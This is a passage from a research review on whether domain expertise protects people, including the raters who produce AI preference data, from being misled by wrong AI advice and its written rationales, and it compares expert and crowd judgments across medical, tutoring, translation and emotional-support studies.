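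Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the lay and physician studies are not directly comparable, so they recruited the medical students to do the physicians' task. Task difficulty therefore can't explain a difference between students and physicians. They compared the groups by the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for age, experience and other factors, this share was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 13.0 points. It was 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

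This is better evidence, but the "deferential" label can also apply to people who ignored the AI. Each participant saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and would then usually be labeled deferential. Students, who know less, would get them all wrong more often. The gap between students and physicians could therefore reflect a difference in persuadability, diagnostic skill, or both.

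The same problem affects another widely reported finding, that the most deferential people were the worst at the task without AI. Among lay people, deferential participants had 65.8% accuracy without AI, and the others had 72.5%. People who are bad at the task are more likely to get both of the cases the AI got wrong wrong themselves, whether or not it influences them, so the definition of deferential would produce some of that gap by itself.

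Accounts of the journal version repeat the expertise claim. Columbia DBMI reports that students were noticeably more deferential to wrong advice than physicians, and that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience." The preprint's estimates of deference don't fall steadily with experience. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years but only 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20, and the second estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the journal version, mentions that clinicians had the harder task but doesn't discuss how their low starting accuracy affects the comparison.

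Physicians also responded differently from lay people to the format of the advice. The prediction alone raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, the reverse of the order for lay people. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. The results still give no sign that explanations made physicians follow the AI more.

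Physicians' confidence may be more useful than their accuracy. With written explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Among lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions weakened that link. Giving more weight to confident ratings would therefore be riskier with lay raters than with physicians.

### Readers judging the same scans

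Radiology allows a fairer comparison because readers with different amounts of training can look at the same images, and most readers interpret a reasonable share of them correctly.

Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul had 10 readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and written rationales from a language model (*Radiology*, August 2026). The assistant had two versions, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when given a radiologist's written description of each scan, while GPT-4o was given the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The readers therefore saw many wrong suggestions, which is rare in this literature.

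Song's team reported its results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio is the number that multiplies the odds when some factor increases, not a ratio of percentages. If readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.14, an acceptance rate of 53%. If they accept 10%, the same ratio raises the rate to 16%.

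Readers were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when the rationales were better (odds ratio 1.71), and less likely when they had more expertise (0.54) or more confidence in their own judgment (0.80). The odds ratio for expertise would lower a 40% acceptance rate to about 26%. Rationale quality and expertise were measured on different scales, so their odds ratios can't be multiplied to conclude that expertise cancels out a good rationale.

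Better rationales also made people more likely to accept correct suggestions, but the effect was apparently smaller. The odds ratio for rejecting a correct suggestion was 0.79, so the odds of accepting one rose by a factor of about 1.27, compared with 1.71 for wrong suggestions.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman with a lump on her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, another kind of tumor, with a rationale that scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted it. A wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one, as this one did, is easier to justify well and would probably fool more people even without a rationale. Song's team did not write good and bad rationales for the same wrong diagnosis, so some of the 1.71 may come from the plausibility of the diagnosis.

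Still, this study is the best evidence in medicine that expertise makes people less likely to accept wrong answers that come with written reasons. It had only ten readers, however. They all had some training in reading scans, though to different degrees, so the study can't show how often someone with no training would accept such answers.

An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), found an effect in the same direction without any text to persuade people. It asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

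None of these groups had the low starting point that complicates the dermatology results. Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by more than a third in absolute terms, although the AI gave no reasons for its suggestions. The radiologists never read images without a suggestion, so part of the drop may come from harder images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes evidence from simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs confirming, not as a demonstrated effect.

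Other comparisons are less informative about wrong advice. Rainey and colleagues compared 40 qualified radiographers with 54 students on X-rays of arms and hands, first with a heatmap and then with the AI's verdict. Both kinds of feedback generally helped, but neither group benefited when the AI was wrong, and students also did not benefit on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Each participant saw only three examinations, too few to rank the groups with confidence.

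Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, reports an experiment led by Susanne Gaube. Emergency and internal medicine physicians read chest X-rays significantly better after receiving AI advice with annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly but became more confident. Non-experts had more to gain from good advice, but that doesn't mean they are easier to mislead with bad advice.

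Expertise can also affect the advice a person receives. AuntMinnie describes a brain MRI experiment in which GPT-4.1 based its suggestions on each reader's written findings. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of those findings. If specialists in such a study make fewer mistakes, they may be resisting bad suggestions or receiving fewer of them. A chatbot user's expertise can similarly affect the answers they get, because they write the prompt, but raters who judge a fixed pair of answers have no influence on what they are shown.

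### What the written reasons add

Experts might follow wrong advice less often because they listen to the AI less, whether or not it explains its answers. Checking this requires a condition where participants see the AI's answer without an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) included this condition for both experts and non-experts.

One experiment compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Everyone completed a short lesson on how to praise students well, for example by praising effort instead of talent. They then judged whether tutors' messages to a student counted as effective praise. This task is among the closest in these experiments to a rater's work, because participants assessed short pieces of text against a guideline.

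GPT-4 supplied a verdict on each message, and the researchers kept its accuracy at 80%. Some verdicts came with written reasons, some with highlighted phrases, and some with both. The table shows how often people answered incorrectly on the messages GPT-4 got wrong. The top row gives their baseline error rates, when they saw no AI output.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
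| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict, written reasons and highlighting | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Averaged over all five conditions, tutors made these errors less often than non-tutors (66.0% compared with 74.4%). This difference was already present with the bare verdict, so it doesn't show that tutors were harder to persuade. Without highlighting, adding written reasons raised tutors' error rate by 9.0 percentage points and non-tutors' by 4.2, and the two groups no longer differed detectably. With highlighting already present, written reasons added 6.4 points for tutors and 4.7 for non-tutors. By the definition of persuadability used here, tutors were at least as persuadable as non-tutors.

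Chen and colleagues did not test whether the reasons affected the two groups differently, and the numbers are small. Each person saw four wrong verdicts per condition, so nine points amounts to about 17 judgments across all 47 tutors. The non-tutors also had less room to get worse. Tutors were less inclined to go along with the AI's verdict in the first place, but the data don't support the idea that being a tutor protects people from a written argument.

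That reluctance also led tutors to override GPT-4 when it was right, and their overall accuracy was lower, at 71.2% compared with 74.7%. In signal detection terms, the groups seem to have differed more in response bias than in discrimination.

The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of messages correctly, compared with 71.4% for the non-tutors. The lesson at the start may have taught the non-tutors most of what they needed. The groups also differed in age, with tutors averaging 22 and non-tutors 39. Developers who hire raters by credentials could easily run into the same problem, because a job title doesn't guarantee that someone is better at the judgment they're hired to make.

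In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task*, Cecil and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Wrong advice consistently lowered performance because people failed to dismiss it. Explaining the advice with heatmaps or charts made little difference. None of the experiments used written arguments, so they are better evidence of how far people follow advice than of how they respond when persuasive written arguments accompany it.

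### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some experiments let people form their own view before they see the AI's answer, while others show it from the start. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders by randomly assigning people to one of them. People who saw the AI's output first then reconsidered each case with the output hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

The order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of lay people or physicians by the second decision, but it may have affected deference. Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI's output came first, although the researchers could not distinguish the increase from chance in any of the four formats. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who read written explanations, and the order made essentially no difference for those who saw only the prediction.

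Columbia DBMI presents the physicians' result as a weak point in the firewall, and quotes Xu saying that written explanations presented first "produced particularly strong deference." The data don't support a claim that strong. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four physicians. After adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds, the gap shrank to 12 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The result also relies on the same flawed definition of deference.

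The possibility still deserves a larger experiment, because raters nearly always work in the AI-first order, with the answers and reasons already on the screen when they open a task. Expert raters may therefore lack whatever protection experts get from having a diagnosis in mind beforehand.

### Familiarity with AI

Evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI makes people harder to mislead. The question matters to developers because frequent chatbot users, who are sometimes treated as a kind of expert, are much easier to find than specialists such as cardiologists.

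Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice that sometimes came from an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to ignore its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among people who knew the most. If that pattern holds for chatbots, raters could get worse as they gain some experience of AI, then improve as they gain more.

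Technical knowledge can also give people new reasons to be impressed by AI explanations. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, though for different reasons.

Xu and colleagues' score for "human-AI collaboration experience" measures trust rather than familiarity. Its four questions ask whether the AI system is trustworthy, reliable, suspicious or harmful. Among lay people, each extra point on the score was associated with a 2.8-point higher share of deferential participants, while among physicians there was no clear relationship. Participants answered the questions after finishing the task, so their trust may have resulted from following the AI rather than caused it. Familiarity and trust are also hard to separate in ordinary life. DHInsights cites a survey by the health research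 group KFF in which heavier users of AI were more likely to trust its output, perhaps because people who distrust it don't become heavy users.

Even when experience with AI makes people more skeptical, it may only shift their response bias, so that they accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. That experience may be enough for raters to catch some errors, such as a citation that looks invented, but it won't help them recognize that a dose of a heart drug is ten times too high.

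People with domain knowledge also need experience with AI, and having both may still not be enough. In one trial in Sánchez's review, a language model's wrong advice misled physicians making diagnoses, even though they had already completed training in AI literacy.

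## Studies of experts alone, and reviews across studies

The radiology comparisons suggest that training gives people some protection from wrong advice, but the wider medical literature supports this less firmly. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who made decisions with AI support. Eleven of these examined whether expertise changed how clinicians used the AI's advice. In four, experts followed it less often than novices did, and in the other seven there was no clear relation.

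### What a count of studies can show

Four of the eleven studies found that experts follow advice less, and seven found no clear relation, which fits a modest protective effect of expertise quite well. "No clear relation" usually means that researchers could not distinguish a difference from chance, which happens often in small studies even when the difference is real. If experts do follow advice less and each study had a 40% chance of detecting this, about four or five of the eleven should detect it. If expertise made no difference and each study had a 5% chance of finding one anyway, four or more would do so less than 1% of the time. This arithmetic assumes that researchers publish null results as readily as positive ones, which is doubtful.

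A count also ignores the size of each effect and each study. In this count, an experiment with 30 clinicians has the same weight as one with 456.

The bigger problem is how the studies defined "expert." Most used years of experience or level of training, so a resident could count as a novice in a study with senior physicians and an expert in a study with students. Everyone in the review had clinical knowledge relevant to the task, so it compares more experienced clinicians with less experienced ones. A crowd worker with no medical training would have less expertise than any of them. If most of the protection from expertise comes in the first few years of training, comparisons among clinicians would miss it.

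Experts who follow advice less often are not necessarily better at rejecting wrong advice. Only two of the studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect recommendations. Jackson and colleagues conclude that expertise mainly predicts how readily a clinician accepts advice of any kind, known in signal detection theory as response bias.

The review's results for explanations are no better. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected performance. It improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians accept wrong advice more often. However, Jackson and colleagues counted anything as an explanation if its designers meant it as one, and most of the reviewed studies used images or video, so these results provide little evidence about written arguments.

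### Written reasons and professional judgment

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is an early experiment on written arguments. The model it used was small, trained on radiology reports, and far less fluent than a current chatbot. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. For a quarter of the images, they saw only the AI's suggestion, such as "pneumonia". For the rest, they also saw a heatmap, a short written explanation, or both.

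Across all the images, the format of the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the advice was wrong, though, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Kayser and colleagues conclude that text leads to overreliance.

Measuring how much explanations persuade people requires a comparison with the AI's suggestion alone, and the evidence from such comparisons is narrower. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one such case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly. Checking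 each sentence of an explanation would not reliably catch such an error, because the individual statements can be true and still not justify the diagnosis.

About 78% of participants still ranked the text first or second of the four formats. Participants also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. As in the study by Palod and colleagues, people preferred a format that made errors harder to catch.

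Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited people with intermediate expertise, who knew too much to rely wholly on the AI but not enough to ignore it. The results therefore don't show how specialist radiologists would respond.

Business coverage has presented an experiment on innovation proposals as stronger evidence about experts than it is. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) calls the participants "228 experienced evaluators", but an earlier version of the research, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes them as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. The experts were affiliated with MIT Solve, the social-impact platform that ran the contest, as employees, financial sponsors or reviewers. A sponsor may know little about global health, the subject of the contest.

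Evaluators decided which of 48 entries should advance. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some also saw its rationale. When GPT-4 failed an entry on an objective criterion, the rationale made no difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when they saw the rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

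The newest version compares the decisions with those of an independent expert panel. According to Wright, recommendations alone brought evaluators' decisions closer to the panel's, but adding rationales removed that benefit. Evaluators followed recommendations to reject especially often when they saw a rationale, "substantially increasing false negatives" (rejections of entries the panel would have advanced). *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) warns that these rejected entries may include unconventional ones with high potential.

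Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time overall, with or without rationales. If so, the rationales mostly changed which recommendations people followed.

The panel's decisions are also opinions, so a "wrongful" rejection is only a disagreement with better-placed judges. But this makes the task more like preference rating, where raters often can't settle the matter by looking up a fact.

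### Experts who form a view first

Two experiments suggest that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer protects people less than one might hope.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on a scale like the standard one for breast findings, which made those ratings wrong but plausible.

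When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), though they might have made some of those mistakes without the AI. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct reading to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The second figure is better evidence of influence because it includes only cases in which the radiologists changed their minds.

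Experience helped somewhat. The most experienced radiologists followed the wrong advice in 30.0% of the AI-first cases, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced. But each group had only two radiologists, and the difference was seven cases out of 60. None of the radiologists saw a written argument. Heatmaps roughly halved the errors at every level of experience, though the heatmap session came last, so practice may explain some of that improvement.

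Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, did test written reasons. The participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital, though the abstract refers to "physicians". The students answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, they spread 100 points across the drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice with or without an explanation, and spread the points again. They earned more for putting points on the right drug. The advice was right on about 73% of the questions.

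The table shows the average number of points on the right drug after the advice, depending on whether the student had favored that drug at the start.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Students who started out right and then received wrong advice lost most of their confidence in the right drug even without an explanation. When the advice came with an explanation, their confidence fell another 14.4 points. These students had written down their own view minutes earlier and had money at stake. Explanations also helped a lot, mainly when students had started out wrong and received right advice.

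Showing the AI's uncertainty did not help either. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if the AI gave probabilities for its top two drugs and by 3.1 points if it named a single drug, though this difference could be due to chance.

Khanna and colleagues claim that competent but uncertain physicians are harmed most when the AI errs. Their evidence comes from students, and "competent" means only that a student's first answers were better than the median. Among competent students who were less confident, explanations of wrong advice lowered the points they put on the right drug from 22.4 to 10.0. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the extra harm to competent students was not statistically significant. The weaker students also could not have fallen by 12.4 points, because they put only 9 to 11 points on the right drug even without an explanation.

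The paper's policy figures contain errors. They come from a model that assumes 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per mistake. By the paper's formula, the 3.3-point average gain from explanations would be worth about $182 billion, not the $1.82 billion it reports. The paper recommends giving explanations only to less competent physicians, but it calculates the benefit by applying the 4.7-point gain in that half of the sample to all diagnoses. Averaged over everyone, the gain would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from giving explanations to all. The experiment is useful evidence that explanations can mislead people who were right, but it doesn't support withholding them from more competent physicians.

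### Experts whom explanations did not mislead

The best evidence on the other side is Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, each diagnosed 20 difficult cases. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

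Radiologists who saw the steps were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the steps helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data on wrong diagnoses only partly support that explanation. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the steps, 30.6% with the short answer and 80.0% with the list of five. So they caught far more errors with the steps than with the list, but no more than with the short answer. Some of the steps' advantage over the short answer probably came from the model, which was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out steps and 15 when it didn't. Radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the steps.

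Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effect of the explanation format from that of the model's accuracy. Step-by-step explanations still did better than the other formats after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. They had no significant effect when the analysis kept only the cases on which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, although with fewer cases an effect would be harder to detect.

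The result still matters for persuadability, because specialists did not accept more wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step answers, which averaged 189 words, than when they saw short answers, which averaged 63. This is weaker evidence than a test against a bare answer would give, because some short answers contained a brief reason. The step-by-step group also made only about 100 judgments of wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

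The radiologists rated the formats as similarly helpful, but they adopted far more of the model's wrong diagnoses with one format than with the others.

Explanations can also make knowledgeable people more suspicious of an AI. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, had 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who saw the AI's explanations reported trusting it less, apparently because they could see where its criteria differed from their own, but they performed no better.

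### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the distance between a person's field and the task. Written reasons did harm among doctors who were not radiologists, students choosing drugs, and contest evaluators who counted as experts because of their affiliation. They did little or no harm among practicing radiologists diagnosing scans. This pattern is suggestive, but some results don't fit it. Song's team found that better rationales led readers with radiology training to accept more wrong suggestions. Spitzer and colleagues found that the steps improved radiologists' accuracy about as much in their own subspecialties as in the sample as a whole, although they did not report whether subspecialists caught more of the model's errors.

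For expertise to help, the task must also contain errors that an expert can recognize. In the MIT Solve contest, the rationales had a clear extra influence on matters of judgment but none on criteria that evaluators could check. In the Milan study, the wrong ratings were only one category away from the AI's original output, so even a specialist had little to object to. Expert raters may therefore help a lot in catching a tenfold dosing error but only a little in deciding which of two reasonable treatment plans is better.

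Format also explains part of the disagreement. A heatmap can warn a trained reader that the AI relied on the wrong part of an image. A written argument gives no such warning unless it contains a visible mistake. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can mislead because it looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. A pair of answers in a rating task could have a similar effect if both are wrong, since the rater has to pick one or call it a tie.

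How firmly people hold a view seems to matter more than whether they formed it before seeing the AI's advice. In Jackson and colleagues' review, two studies found that less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and one found that people did better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment. The last result is not surprising if the AI is usually right, since committing to an answer early also makes people slower to accept good advice.

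An expert's skill relative to the model matters too. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help. When a specialist rejects an answer from a model that accurate, the specialist may well be wrong. If developers hire specialists to judge questions at the edge of the specialists' knowledge, the ratings may be more skeptical than a crowd worker's but not much more accurate.

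## Expert and crowd ratings of the same model answers

In another group of studies, experts and crowd workers rate the same finished texts. These ratings are much closer to what developers collect than the results of the experiments described so far, in which most participants were taking advice. If the two groups rate differently, they will produce different preference data, whatever the reason.

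A gap between expert and crowd ratings can come from differences in knowledge, effort, or ideas of what a good answer is, and it is hard to establish which is responsible. Studies comparing the two groups rarely include a version of the answer without its explanation, so they can't directly measure how much the explanation persuades raters. They also define "expert" loosely. The experts in one well-known study were the paper's own authors, and in another they were people with a master's degree in any subject.

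### Planted errors and assertive answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested what raters notice. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, while others contained deliberate factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons between versions. Twenty "experts", who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the same pairs.

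Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 points. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the result was unexpected. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

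Under the Elo formula, equal ratings give a win probability of 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 250 gives 0.81. The Bradley-Terry formula in reward models also converts the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer is preferred.

| Kind of answer | Length | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct | Short | 970 | 1029 |
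| One minor factual error | Long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | Long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors | Short | 937 | 832 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | Long | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowd workers rated a long answer full of major errors above a short correct one (expected score 0.58), while experts favored the short correct answer (0.69). The two groups' verdicts on the same pairs agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

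When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy separately, the workers still barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Their judgments gave short answers with several major errors an Elo rating of 955 and short correct answers 963, which means they would prefer the correct answer only about half the time. Experts' judgments gave ratings of 787 and 1040.

The errors needed little expertise to spot, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that experts are harder to fool. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. Wu and Aji had removed questions on subjects such as coding and mathematics. Their crowd workers probably missed the errors because they read quickly. They could answer after only 20 seconds, while the experts took about two minutes per pair. The experts were also less reliable on small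 errors, such as an invented name. When rating accuracy alone, they put long answers with one minor error only 90 points below correct ones. Gaps of that size are rough estimates because there were so few expert comparisons.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of model answers instead of planting errors in them. They gave several models a hidden instruction to write either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, a second rated its overall quality, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples themselves, as a stand-in for expert judgment.

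Crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than the authors did, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in answers in the model's normal tone, while the authors found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

This is close to persuadability, because changing the presentation changed what raters accepted. But the instructions also changed the content, and Hosking and colleagues could see each answer's tone while checking it and knew what they expected to find. They acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), but raters may call an answer assertive because they already think it is good.

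The researchers found some direct evidence of this kind of spillover by sometimes showing workers an answer written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked it down for irrelevance, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. Their bad impression of the answer's relevance affected their judgment of its facts, and a good impression can presumably do the same.

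If effort explains much of the gap, non-experts who read carefully should come closer to experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this for labeling texts. Across three studies, it found no evidence that attentive non-experts disagreed more with the original expert labels than with each other. Close reading may be enough to label a text, but people can't judge whether a drug dose is right by close reading alone.

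### Emotional support

Wu and Aji tested models from 2023, as did Hosking's team, and the errors of those models were often easier to see than those of current models. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison, with nearly 9,000 answers from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

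The friend and therapist versions both offered more comfort than the default. The friend version also agreed more often with the poster's account of what caused the problem or who was to blame, which Chi and colleagues call endorsement, and it offered fewer alternative interpretations. The therapist version endorsed less often than the default and offered more alternative interpretations.

Lay raters, by majority vote, detected endorsement in only 60% of the answers where both clinically trained raters found it. They also flagged endorsement in about 14% of the answers that did not contain it. They rated the friend and the therapist as similarly helpful and desirable.

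The poster may be right about a bad boss, so endorsement isn't necessarily a fault. But lay raters can hardly weigh an endorsement they haven't noticed. A developer who asked them only which answer was more helpful would learn little about whether the model was reinforcing a one-sided story.

An earlier paper, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), found a similar difference between experts and crowd workers. Three communication experts and a larger group of crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions about the replies, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The supporters were people, not AI models, but the rating task is similar.

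The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more, or showed understanding.

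Generous scoring alone would rarely change which of two replies a rater chooses. Mistaking a dismissive reply for a supportive one is more serious because it can reverse the choice. In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

Kumar and colleagues report that the gap was not closed by giving crowd workers an hour of training, on one dataset, or by averaging several workers' ratings, on another. Both comparisons are limited because the first dataset had only one worker per conversation and the second typically had three.

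The experts' ratings are not necessarily correct. On six questions, the people who had sought support also rated the replies, and the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts' were (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the support seekers may both have inflated their ratings to be nice. That is possible, but the person who received a reply is well placed to judge whether it would make someone feel understood.

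### Lessons from machine translation

Machine translation researchers met this problem years before chatbots. According to *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), an early claim that machine translation had matched human quality relied on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. An earlier project covering 11 languages had found that crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

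Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark and classify individual errors in translations from a 2020 competition. Crowd ratings of the same systems correlated poorly with the professionals' assessments and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd did.

But the professionals had a different task as well as more expertise. Their error marking revealed a large quality gap between human and machine translations, which did not show up clearly when professional translators gave simpler overall ratings. Asking an expert for a single overall score may therefore miss much of what the expert knows.

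Even with this detailed method, the professionals did not agree closely. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which was better than simpler methods achieved. A crowd worker who disagrees with one translator may well agree with another, so researchers need to know how often experts disagree among themselves before they can interpret a gap between experts and the crowd.

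### MultiPref

In MultiPref, a public preference dataset, two experts and two crowd workers judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, so their ratings can be compared. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's creators judged expertise by education, such as whether a rater had a bachelor's or a graduate degree. A degree alone doesn't show that a rater knows the subject of a particular answer.

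Zhang and colleagues found that raters in MultiPref favored opposite answers in about 39% of pairs, leaving out cases where every preference was slight. The weighted kappa across all raters was only 0.27. In HelpSteer2, where crowd workers scored each answer separately, the figures were 24% and 0.39. The two datasets also differed in prompts, answers and rating methods, so this comparison doesn't show that including experts caused the greater disagreement in MultiPref.

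Much of the disagreement was within the groups. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other on only 2,885 pairs (27.6%). On the rest, at least one group was split, so the outcome depended partly on which expert or crowd worker rated the pair. Restricting the comparison to the 2,885 clear cases removes that problem but also removes many of the difficult pairs, where expertise might matter most.

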